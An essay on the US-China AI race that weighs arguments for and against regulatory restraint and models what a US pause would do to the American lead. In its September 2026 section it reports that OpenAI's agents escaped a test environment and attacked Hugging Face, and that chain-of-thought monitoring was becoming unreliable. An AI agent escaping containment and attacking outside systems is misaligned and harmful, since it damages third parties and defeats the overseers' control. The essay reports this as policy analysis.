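In May, Trump refused to regulate because America was ahead, and in July people warned against regulation because it no longer was. Someone could hold both views, for instance if they think a lead of any size is worth protecting. But then their conclusion doesn't depend on the length of the lag, and neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K3 is evidence for it. A race advocate who thinks the lag does matter should be able to say how long it would have to be before a month of testing became acceptable. None of the statements collected here, from Sacks's post to the warnings about K3,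 includes such a figure.

K3's fall in the rankings suggests that a single release is weak evidence of a lasting change in who leads. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by the middle of September the model had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

That September, shortly before Xi Jinping was due to visit Trump in Washington, opponents of AI rules had to contend with a renewed public debate about AI's dangers. Both governments voiced concern about the risks while their companies kept racing. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political and ideological security. He also wrote that systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT make it easier to find weaknesses in software and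 turn them into weapons. Trump's June order responded to much the same danger. But Chen presented it as a threat from American models, and a government could answer such a threat by building stronger models as well as by agreeing to limits.

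## How restraint advocates used the episode

Restraint advocates drew at least four arguments from DeepSeek's releases, which do not fit together well because one depends on the United States still being ahead and another works best if China has caught up.

### Still ahead, so free to be careful

Eight days after R1's release, Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, came close to making the simplest of the four arguments in *What DeepSeek’s breakthrough says (and doesn’t say) about the ‘AI race’* (2025). She thought it premature to conclude that export controls had failed. Chinese firms had stockpiled Dutch chipmaking machines before the restrictions took effect, and she recalled that the advanced chip in a phone Huawei announced in late 2023 had then seemed to show that China no longer needed foreign equipment. She thought DeepSeek was benefiting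 from a similar stock of older chips. She also called it disingenuous to argue that governing AI at home would hobble the United States in competition with China.

To get from there to a case for restraint, one needs these premises:

1. American labs are still ahead.
2. Their lead is longer than the delay that caution would cause.
3. The extra time makes AI safer.

Thibaut argued for something like the first. The third comes from a different literature, which includes *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI will be safe, and that automating safety research shortens that time but doesn't eliminate it.

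The measurements for 2026 support the first premise. They support the second for a few weeks of testing, but for a long moratorium only if Chinese labs slow down too.

The lead over China belongs to American labs collectively, but the decision to slow down usually belongs to one lab, whose nearest competitor is probably American. Anthropic's safety policy illustrates this. According to *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if the risks became too high. In February 2026 it changed the policy to delay development only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. If Anthropic is level with OpenAI, the first condition isn't met, even if every Chinese lab is two years behind. A law that binds all American developers avoids this problem, so the argument supports legislation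 better than it supports voluntary caution.

### Goldstein and Salib's case for a truce

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that if China had caught up, the closeness of the race would be the best possible reason to call it off. Race advocates would instead conclude that America must run harder. Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out.

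They ask the reader to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts at the 9.5-mile mark, with the opponent at mile zero, should run. If both start at mile zero and have no other choice, both should run as fast as they can. But if they can agree to cancel the race, so that nobody gets the money or gets shot, they obviously should.

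A little algebra shows what the story assumes. Let G be what a country gains by winning, compared with the status quo, and D what it loses by losing, both on a scale that already includes its dislike of risk. If its chance of winning is p, racing is worth

pG − (1 − p)D,

and a truce is worth zero. Racing is better only if

p > D / (G + D).

If losing is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 90%. At 50%, it should prefer a truce. The outcome is also most uncertain at 50%, which matters to anyone who dislikes risk.

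Both countries would have to agree to a truce, however. If the stakes are the same for both, each would agree if its own chance of winning was below 90%, so a deal is possible whenever the US chance is between 10% and 90%, a much wider range than near-parity. But if losing is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, and whichever country is even slightly ahead will refuse. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how bad losing would be as on how close the race is. Goldstein and Salib adopt the race advocates' own view that the loser will be dominated at best and perhaps destroyed.

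They add that the two countries would give up little except dominance under a truce. Both could still have economic growth, scientific discoveries and new cures without either one winning. Their case rests on each country's self-interest, and they mention the danger to humanity as a whole only as a further reason.

### Races with momentum

Goldstein and Salib also consider an objection to their analogy. The prize in a footrace is the same whether the runner wins by an inch or a mile, but a bigger lead in AI may bring a bigger reward, and the reward may grow faster than the lead. In their illustration, AI that is 5% better than the opponent's captures an extra 5% of the world economy, while AI that is 10% better captures an extra 20%. This model would be right if AI begins to speed up economic or military growth and a country can reinvest the gains in better AI. They call this a race with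 momentum.

They argue that in a race with momentum, a country should invest more the further ahead it already is. An extra step gains the least when two countries are nearly tied. The opponent can also match each step, so neither country gets far enough ahead for further steps to become more valuable.

This reply is weaker than the rest of the article. In the article's example, the first five points of advantage are worth 5% and the next five are worth 15%. A country can't gain the second five without the first, so one that plans ahead will value the first five at much more than 5%. If small leads do grow by themselves, a small push matters most during a tie, because it can decide who gets all the gains that follow.

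Their point about matching still holds. If both countries push equally hard, neither gains, and both would be better off if neither pushed. Momentum makes a truce more valuable but also more tempting to break, since a country that pushes while the other keeps its word may end up far ahead.

### The joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose that the American and Chinese governments create a joint AI laboratory, something like a cross between DeepSeek and OpenAI, with one chief executive from each country. The governments would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue. Because both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, neither would be tempted to attack before the other caught up, or to start a war now because it expected to be weaker later.

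The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier, or each country would suspect the other of secretly having something better. The laboratory's proponents cite New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and inspected each other's, as a precedent for checking. Its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, which they take as a reason to defuse other conflicts, including the one over Taiwan. They think AI is easier to police than it looks, because the best models need large, conspicuous industrial facilities. Inspectors would need to confirm only that no model was better than the laboratory's, without having to know about every model.

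They anticipated that readers would bring up DeepSeek, and answered that a company that can match o1 with a small cluster could do far better with a huge one. That is true if the huge cluster is under inspection. But DeepSeek's history suggests that inspection would be difficult. Estimates of its chip stock range from about 20,000 to 50,000, and nobody outside the company can say which is right. Chinese companies also rent chips in third countries. And once V3 existed, DeepSeek turned it into R1 with 512 chips in less than two weeks. Such an improvement would be inconspicuous, although it needs a strong base model to start from.

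Efficiency gains would make a secret programme harder to detect every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues found, then in three years a secret programme could match today's largest training run with about 1/22 of the compute (2.8³ ≈ 22). Either inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, or the joint laboratory would have to improve fast enough to stay ahead of anything that could be hidden. In the second case, the two countries would no longer be racing each other, but AI would advance about as quickly as before. Goldstein and Salib offer a way to avoid domination by a rival, but someone whose main worry is losing control of AI would also need an agreement on the speed of development.

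A shared laboratory would also teach engineers from both countries everything they needed to build a secret one. Employees would go home knowing which methods worked, and R1 showed how much a capable lab can do with even less knowledge.

### If followers catch up, nobody wins for long

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) that the AI race offered no lasting prize. *MIT Technology Review* published their article the day after R1's release, and its evidence about DeepSeek came from the November preview. They wrote that American hopes of winning had rested mostly on an early advantage in chips, which would not last because Chinese labs were now getting nearly equivalent results from a small fraction of the compute. They also wrote that the gap between the best American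 and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared" and that chip controls were pushing China toward self-sufficiency. Even Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary and a firm supporter of the controls, had called using them to hold China back a "fool's errand".

They also thought Washington was wrong to see China as the main threat. According to a summary by the reference site Longterm Wiki, they saw a greater danger in extremist groups that use AI as a weapon, because the threat of retaliation can deter a government but not a group willing to cause harm whatever the consequences. They wanted the United States and China to identify and reduce such threats together.

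The claim that the gap had disappeared was wrong even when it was first made. R1 was three to four months behind the o1 series, and no Chinese model had come near o3. Cheap training also does not cancel an advantage in chips, since the side with more chips can use the same methods.

The argument doesn't need that claim, only that followers keep catching up. But if Chinese labs match every American model after six months, the United States is always six months ahead, and that lead may be worth having. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Even without a permanent lead, a country that has such a model six months before its rival can repair its own systems first or break into the rival's.

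The argument is stronger against premise 5, that being passed by China is worse than the risks of haste. If catching up is cheap, American labs that lost their lead by slowing down could also regain it, unless self-improving AI makes the next lead permanent.

But the low cost of catching up is also a problem for restraint. The methods that let DeepSeek follow OpenAI would in time let smaller groups follow DeepSeek, including some of those that worried Graylin and Triolo. Unless the followers slow down too, a slowdown in the leading country would delay this but not prevent it.

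### Whether China is racing toward general AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls it a "dangerous fiction" that the US and China are racing to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that would let one of them dominate everyone else. The idea is dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. His remark appears in Transformer's history of the race argument, which also collects the evidence on what China's government wants. He and the article's author wrote a longer paper on the race argument together.

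China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It focuses on using AI across industry, above all to help an economy with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but only promises to "explore development paths" toward it. The main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Most tellingly, the government has not gathered the country's chips into one place, which a state programme to build AGI would require.

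American claims that China is racing to build AGI have sometimes served the interests of the people making them. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that his account was a sales pitch.

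Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says Chinese developers are competing in other areas, such as efficiency, adoption and robots. On Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* in June 2026, he said the idea of an AI race "flattens everything". Some leading Chinese scientists don't think larger language models lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argues that real general intelligence needs a body.

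The obvious objection is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer answers that they invest a fraction of what Western labs do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But DeepSeek matched o1 on mathematics within months on a budget that looked far too small, so a small budget is weak evidence that a company isn't serious about its aims.

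Government plans also describe only what officials want now. If an American lab visibly built AGI, they might change their minds within a week, as Americans did after the launch of Sputnik. So there is good evidence that Beijing has not begun a crash programme, but that evidence is a poor guide to whether it would begin one.

For the restraint argument, the distinction between China's government and its companies matters mainly if America slows. A government that cares about AI adoption would then have little reason to fund an attempt to overtake the United States. That would reinforce the claim Toner, Xiao and Ding made in 2023 that Chinese AI development follows in America's slipstream. Companies that want AGI would presumably keep pursuing it with the chips and money they could find.

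### Bengio's answer to the race advocates

Unlike all of these, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, agreed with race advocates that DeepSeek had made the competition closer, but he saw this as the danger. Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, reported his remarks in February 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris for which he had led an international report on AI safety. Bengio complained that effort was going into winning the race rather than into making sure that nobody builds "something that blows up in our face". He warned that military and economic races lead people to cut corners.

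In an interview that the VinFuture Prize published as *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he also raised a concern about DeepSeek's open weights. He said that cheaper, freely available models help honest users, but that terrorists could also use them for cyberattacks or even to develop biological weapons.

Bengio can accept premises 2 and 4 but rejects the remedy, because racing faster increases the risk he fears most. A race advocate can reply that if China keeps racing, an American lab that stops cutting corners may only ensure that the most powerful AI comes from someone who does cut them. Anthropic's researchers reason similarly about other American companies, according to a former colleague. Bengio's point is therefore a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show what the US should do without one.

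### Opposite facts, same conclusion

Thibaut's argument gets stronger as America's lead over China grows, while Goldstein and Salib's gets stronger as it shrinks. If both count in favour of restraint, no measurement of the gap could count against it. Race advocates have the same problem, since in 2026 they cited both America's lead and the apparent loss of that lead after Kimi K3 as arguments against regulation.

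It is sometimes reasonable to argue both from the possibility that China is behind and from the possibility that it is level with the United States. Goldstein and Salib do this openly, doubting that China is level and then asking what would follow if it were. But they also say that a runner with a 9.5-mile head start in a ten-mile race should run, which is what race advocates say about a large American lead. By their own numbers, the runner could walk and still win. Walking the last half mile at three miles an hour would take ten minutes, and the opponent would have to run at 60 miles an hour to finish first.

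Restraint advocates can be consistent by tying the kind of restraint they support to the size of the American lead. The United States can slow down alone while its lead is long, but only together with China when the lead is short. At today's gap, this view rules out a long pause unless China would slow as well.

Race advocates can make their argument consistent by claiming that a lead will soon become permanent, which would make it urgent both to keep a small lead and to exploit a large one. They could be right, but no lead so far has been permanent, and the longest lag in Epoch AI's record was 14 months.

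Each position implies that certain things won't happen, and would be embarrassed if they did:

| Position | Gap that suits it | Embarrassing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| America's lead leaves room for caution | Long | A Chinese model leads on broad private tests, or reaches a major new capability first |
| Near-parity makes a truce rational | Short | A secret project that inspectors would have missed passes the known frontier |
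| No lead lasts | Any that followers can close | Chinese labs try for years to match an American capability and fail |
| China is not racing toward general AI | Any | Beijing concentrates the country's chips in one or two labs to build it |
| A closer race is a more dangerous one (Bengio) | Short | Labs test longer and add safeguards as their rivals draw near |
| America must hurry because its lead is short | Short | American labs keep their lead for years under a strict testing law |
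| America must hurry to use its long lead | Long | A long lead disappears and leaves no lasting advantage |

The evidence on Bengio's claim is mixed. Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on being ahead, as he would have predicted. But in the summer of 2026, when the race was about as close as it had ever been, OpenAI paused part of its development because its agents had broken into another company.

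### The calls of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. The attack changed who was asking for restraint. The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI down deliberately. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It also said that the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier did not yet exist, whereas Goldstein and Salib had suggested sixteen months earlier that New START showed how to do this.

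The calls grew much more urgent in the second week of September. On the 6th, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He explained that reading models' chains of thought, the company's main way of checking them, was becoming less reliable. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

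Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the following days, the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

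Few restraint advocates said much about China. Pachocki's essay does not mention it. He asks governments to make international coordination a top priority, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. But he also says the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. A reader worried about Chinese AI could take that as a reason to continue.

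Dean Ball, who works on long-range strategy at OpenAI, was the main drafter of the White House plan "Winning the Race". In an interview, *Dean Ball (OpenAI)* (Berruezo, 2026), he said that he had never liked the title and that "an arms race here benefits nobody". But he was speaking as a private citizen, and left policy toward China to elected leaders. He suggested slowing the growth of AI's intelligence for six to 12 months while researchers work on ways to monitor it. Chinese labs needed an estimated nine to 11 months to match the best American model of the spring. Even a complete six-month halt, which would go further than Ball's slowdown, would therefore probably have ended before they caught up, though a 12-month halt would not.

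Coxon, the most direct of the advocates, wrote that agreements between American labs had become more viable since the attack on Hugging Face, but he did not feel that the world was on track to prevent a global race. Preventing it might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up AI's work on improving itself, according to a profile in The Bhutanese. An agreement among American companies would solve the problem that Anthropic's policy runs into, since none would lose ground to another, but it would use up some of their lead over China.

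All three based their cases on what their own companies had seen in the newest models, rather than on the size of that lead. Those reasons would be just as good whether China were three years behind or had caught up.

On the day that Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the US government's familiar reply: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Earlier in the year, the US and China had been weighing official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Transformer cites.

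The next day a Chinese commentary gave almost the mirror image of his answer. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), whose title means "We must not be scared by Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI", told Chinese readers that a follower who slows down never catches up. It accused Pachocki of arguing both that OpenAI must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, and predicted that only the first would happen. It concluded that China should keep its own pace and use the time while local opposition to data centres holds America back.

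This was one opinion piece, and it does not show what Beijing would accept, but it contains an objection that the American calls for coordination had not addressed. Its author sees international coordination, outside audits and mandatory standards as ways to write the current ranking of the two industries into law. If both countries slow down equally, China stays as far behind as it was when they signed. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would meet this objection because both countries would own the best model, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

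## What a US slowdown would cost: a worked calculation

Bessent said that the US can't pause because China won't, but he didn't say how much of its lead the US would lose by pausing. Few people on either side have tried to work it out. An early newsletter article, Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, identified the two quantities that matter as how much regulation holds back innovation and how large the American lead is. It concluded that the lead was large enough to allow for guardrails, but didn't estimate how much of the lead they would use up.

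A simple model can show how a slowdown of a given size would change the US lead. Its results are illustrations rather than estimates, because nobody has measured its most important input, which is how fast Chinese labs would advance without an American lead to follow.

### A model with one unknown

Measure capability in months of normal US progress, so that the US normally advances by one month every month. Call the gap between the two countries g. China's progress each month is then

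r + k × g.

Here r is China's independent pace, or how fast its labs would advance if they were level with the Americans and had nobody to follow. The second term is what they gain from being behind, through American papers, products and distilled outputs, and k is the gain for each month of gap. Chinese labs can only follow if r is 0, and don't need the Americans at all if r is 1.

The gap holds steady when China moves as fast as the US, so r + k × g = 1. Setting g to seven months, the average lag that Epoch AI found, gives

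k = (1 − r) / 7.

That leaves r as the only unknown. If r is 1, k is 0; if r is 0.3, k is 0.1; and if r is 0, k is about 0.14. All three cases produce the same seven-month gap as long as the US keeps up its pace, so we can't determine which is right from the size of the gap. Fluctuations in the gap might distinguish them, because with r = 1 nothing would pull it back to seven months after an unusually good or bad release. But three years of irregular releases are too short a record for that test.

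The evidence from R1 suggests that r lies between the extremes. The middle case uses 0.3 only because it is convenient.

### A six-month pause

Suppose the US stops completely. The gap then shrinks every month by whatever progress China makes. With r = 0.3, China starts at full speed (0.3 + 0.1 × 7 = 1), slows to 0.8 when the gap is down to five months, and would be moving at only 0.3 by the time it drew level. After t months of pause, the gap is

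g = (7 + r/k) × e^(−kt) − r/k,

or simply 7 − t if r is 1.

| | r = 1 (independent) | r = 0.3 | r = 0 (only follows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a three-month pause | 4.0 months | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Gap after a six-month pause | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap a year after the six-month pause ends | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Length of pause that lets China draw level | 7 months | 12 months | Never |

China's dependence on the US makes little difference in the first few months of a pause. Even Chinese labs that can only follow American ones would slow down gradually, because they would start the pause with seven months of American work to catch up on.

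Dependence matters much more after the US resumes, when it pulls away from a follower that now has less to copy. With r = 0.3, the US regains half of the lost lead in about seven months, and with r = 0 in about five. With r = 1 it regains none, because both countries advance at the same speed from then on.

The value of r also matters for long pauses. China would catch up after 7 × ln(1/r) / (1 − r) months, which is about ten months if r is 0.5 and 18 if r is 0.1. It would then have nobody to follow and could advance only at its independent pace, r. With r = 0.3, a two-year pause would leave China 3.6 months ahead, and the US could close that gap about five months after resuming.

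The lag is usually measured as the time since the US first reached China's current level, which would be misleading during a pause. With r = 0.3, the US would lead by 2.5 months of progress after six months of a pause, but it would have first reached China's level 8.5 months earlier, 2.5 months before the pause began. The measured lag would have grown from 7 months to 8.5 even though the lead had shrunk.

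The result also depends on the starting gap. If the gap is four months, the low end of the measurements for 2026, a six-month pause leaves the US about nine days ahead with r = 0.3 and China two months ahead with r = 1.

Amodei had a much longer lead in mind when he discussed this trade-off with ChinaTalk in February 2025. He called the argument that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down "absolutely correct", but suggested that if export controls could put the US two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. In the model, a six-month pause from a 24-month lead leaves between 18 and 18.7 months, whatever r is. His plan would therefore keep the US ahead even if Chinese labs were fully independent, but the US has never had a two-year lead in Epoch AI's record.

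### Spreading out the same delay

If, instead of pausing, the US permanently advances 10% more slowly, the gap holds steady when China advances at 0.9 times the original US rate. With r = 0.3, that happens at a gap of six months (0.3 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.9), and with r = 0, at 6.3 months. With r = 1, the gap shrinks by a tenth of a month each month until China draws level after 70 months.

A 10% slowdown over five years, a year at half speed, and a six-month pause each delay US progress by six months, but they have very different effects on the lead.

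| How the US gives up six months of progress | Smallest gap if r = 1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause for six months | 1.0 months | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Half speed for a year | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 10% slower for five years | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

If Chinese labs depend on American ones, a gradual slowdown slows them too, and the US keeps most of its lead. Otherwise, the US loses the same six months however it spreads them out. Even with a gradual slowdown, China would eventually pass the US if the US went on for years at a pace below r.

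### What the model leaves out

In the model, China's rate of progress depends only on its own ideas and American examples, but a chip shortage could slow it further. The seven-month gap already reflects the chip export controls of 2023 to 2025, so only a change in those controls would alter the result. If tighter controls cut China's progress by a tenth, whatever the size of the gap, the steady gap with r = 0.3 would rise from 7 to 8.1 months.

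Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, argues that stopping smuggling, offshore computing and distillation might secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the US had a 12-month lead, a six-month pause would leave it six to seven months ahead, about its average lead so far.

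Selling China better chips has the opposite effect. When the administration decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, *AI 146 Chipping In* warned that large-scale sales would let China make up much of its compute shortfall.

If American companies' finished but unreleased models add two months to the US lead, a pause in training starts from a gap of nine months, and the US loses less of its lead than the table suggests. Chinese labs also can't study or distil a model they can't use, so they gain less from following when American companies hold models back. The advantage would be smaller if Chinese labs had unreleased models of their own, or if American companies released theirs during the pause.

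The model assumes that the US normally progresses at a constant rate. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, a lead of the same number of months will represent far more progress. *Why America Wins*, a defence of the AI 2027 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a case in which near-superintelligent AIs multiply a lab's research talent a thousandfold. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers still have to share the same chips for their experiments. At that speed, a one-month lead would equal about two years of progress at the normal rate.

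This makes a pause more harmful if it lets China reach that stage first. With r = 0.3, China would get there first only if the pause lasted more than a year. A commenter on the blog Strange Loop Canon doubted that being first would settle the matter, since a competitor that arrives a few months later could improve faster and still win. He conceded that his argument fails if the leader can shut others out, for instance by buying all the chips.

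An American pause might prompt Beijing to try to take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, with barely 1% at DeepSeek, and that the government could gather 10% into a single national project. The leading American company would have 15 to 20%. If pooling chips doubled r from 0.3 to 0.6 throughout a six-month pause, the gap would fall to 1.1 months instead of 2.5, and China could catch up in under eight months.

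China might also slow down. If both countries stopped or slowed by the same proportion, the gap would stay at seven months. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the US and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei doubted that two rival powers would stop without compelling evidence of danger, though he thought lesser agreements might make things 10% safer.

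The model treats progress as smooth, so it can't represent the risk that a country breaks a joint slowdown and advances suddenly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses a plan in which companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Unused chips and algorithms would pile up. A country that broke the agreement could use all the banned techniques at once, and might have superintelligence within a week. If the US paused alone, a smaller backlog would help it, since American labs could restart with several months of new chips and untested ideas.

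### Alexander's estimate of what the rules cost

The calculation above takes the size of the slowdown as given. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (November 2024), Claudia Wilson argued that testing costs too little, compared with training, to slow innovation. A year later, the blogger Scott Alexander went further and estimated the effect on the race in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten post (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2 December 2025).

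Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. He reasoned as follows:

1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might need $25 million.
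2. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure ten times as high, or 1%.
4. The next demands, for outside audits and for chips that reveal their location, might add another 1%.
5. The US has about ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2% more, it can train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times.

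He equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% advantage in compute equals a lead of three to six days (ln 1.02 / ln 10 = 0.0086 of one to two years). The gap model gives much the same answer if a 2% higher cost means 2% slower progress. With r = 0.3, the gap settles at 6.8 months, a loss of six days. With r = 1, the US would lose about a week every year.

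The tenfold figure is probably too high. The AI Futures Project's shares imply a fivefold advantage, and the White House's estimate of the US share implies only that it is at least 2.8-fold. A smaller advantage hardly changes the delay caused by the rules, because 2% of compute is worth the same number of days whatever the ratio, but it does mean the US has a shorter lead to begin with. Alexander thought chip sales were a much greater threat to that lead because, by one projection, they could reduce the American advantage to about twofold. By his conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months.

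### The objections

The third step is the weakest, because it depends on informal advice from an unstated number of people. Rohit Krishnan disputed it in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He argued that compliance slows a whole organisation by far more than its share of the budget. His example was Facebook's legal department, which has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but in his view slows the business by much more than 2.5%. He also doubted that the young researchers labs compete for would want more compliance work.

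Alexander replied in the comments that he had already multiplied the cost of testing by ten to account for this friction, so adding it again would count it twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he saw it as "a structural limit on velocity". Krishnan was willing to accept 1 to 2% for the extra cost.

Alexander and Krishnan were partly talking about different quantities, cost and speed. A company can pay 1% more without training its models any later, but if every experiment has to wait for a sign-off, spending more may not help. The input to the gap model is the loss of speed, which Alexander inferred from cost and Krishnan never estimated. If Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten and the US slows by 20%, the gap settles at five months with r = 0.3. With r = 1, China catches up in just under three years.

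Krishnan also argued that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander had accepted that stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially. But he thought modest rules now could prevent a disaster that would lead to much harsher ones, and that even a small incident might cause a panic.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had chosen cheap examples. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten wrote that verifying the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres, which would cost far more than 1%. Another pointed out that safety advocates often ask for a cap on training compute at the level of the last frontier models. The cost of such a cap grows as companies buy more chips that they aren't allowed to use for larger runs. Alexander's percentages don't apply to this kind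 of cap, which is closer to the pauses and lasting slowdowns in the tables.

Proposals have also become more demanding since he wrote. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block the release of a model that fails. Such a rule need not delay training directly, but a company whose release was blocked would lose revenue, and that loss could slow its research if it needed the money for the next training run.

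Finally, Alexander argued that safety rules might even lengthen the American lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. In the gap model, better security lowers k, which measures how much China gains from following. With r = 0.3, a rule that slows the US by 2% leaves the gap about the same if it also cuts k by 3%. If it cuts k by 10%, the gap grows from 7 months to about 7.6. Krishnan replied that labs already guard their models because they are worth billions, and that theft did not seem to be driving Chinese progress. If Chinese labs are fully independent (r = 1), better secrecy doesn't slow them, and the rule only slows the US.
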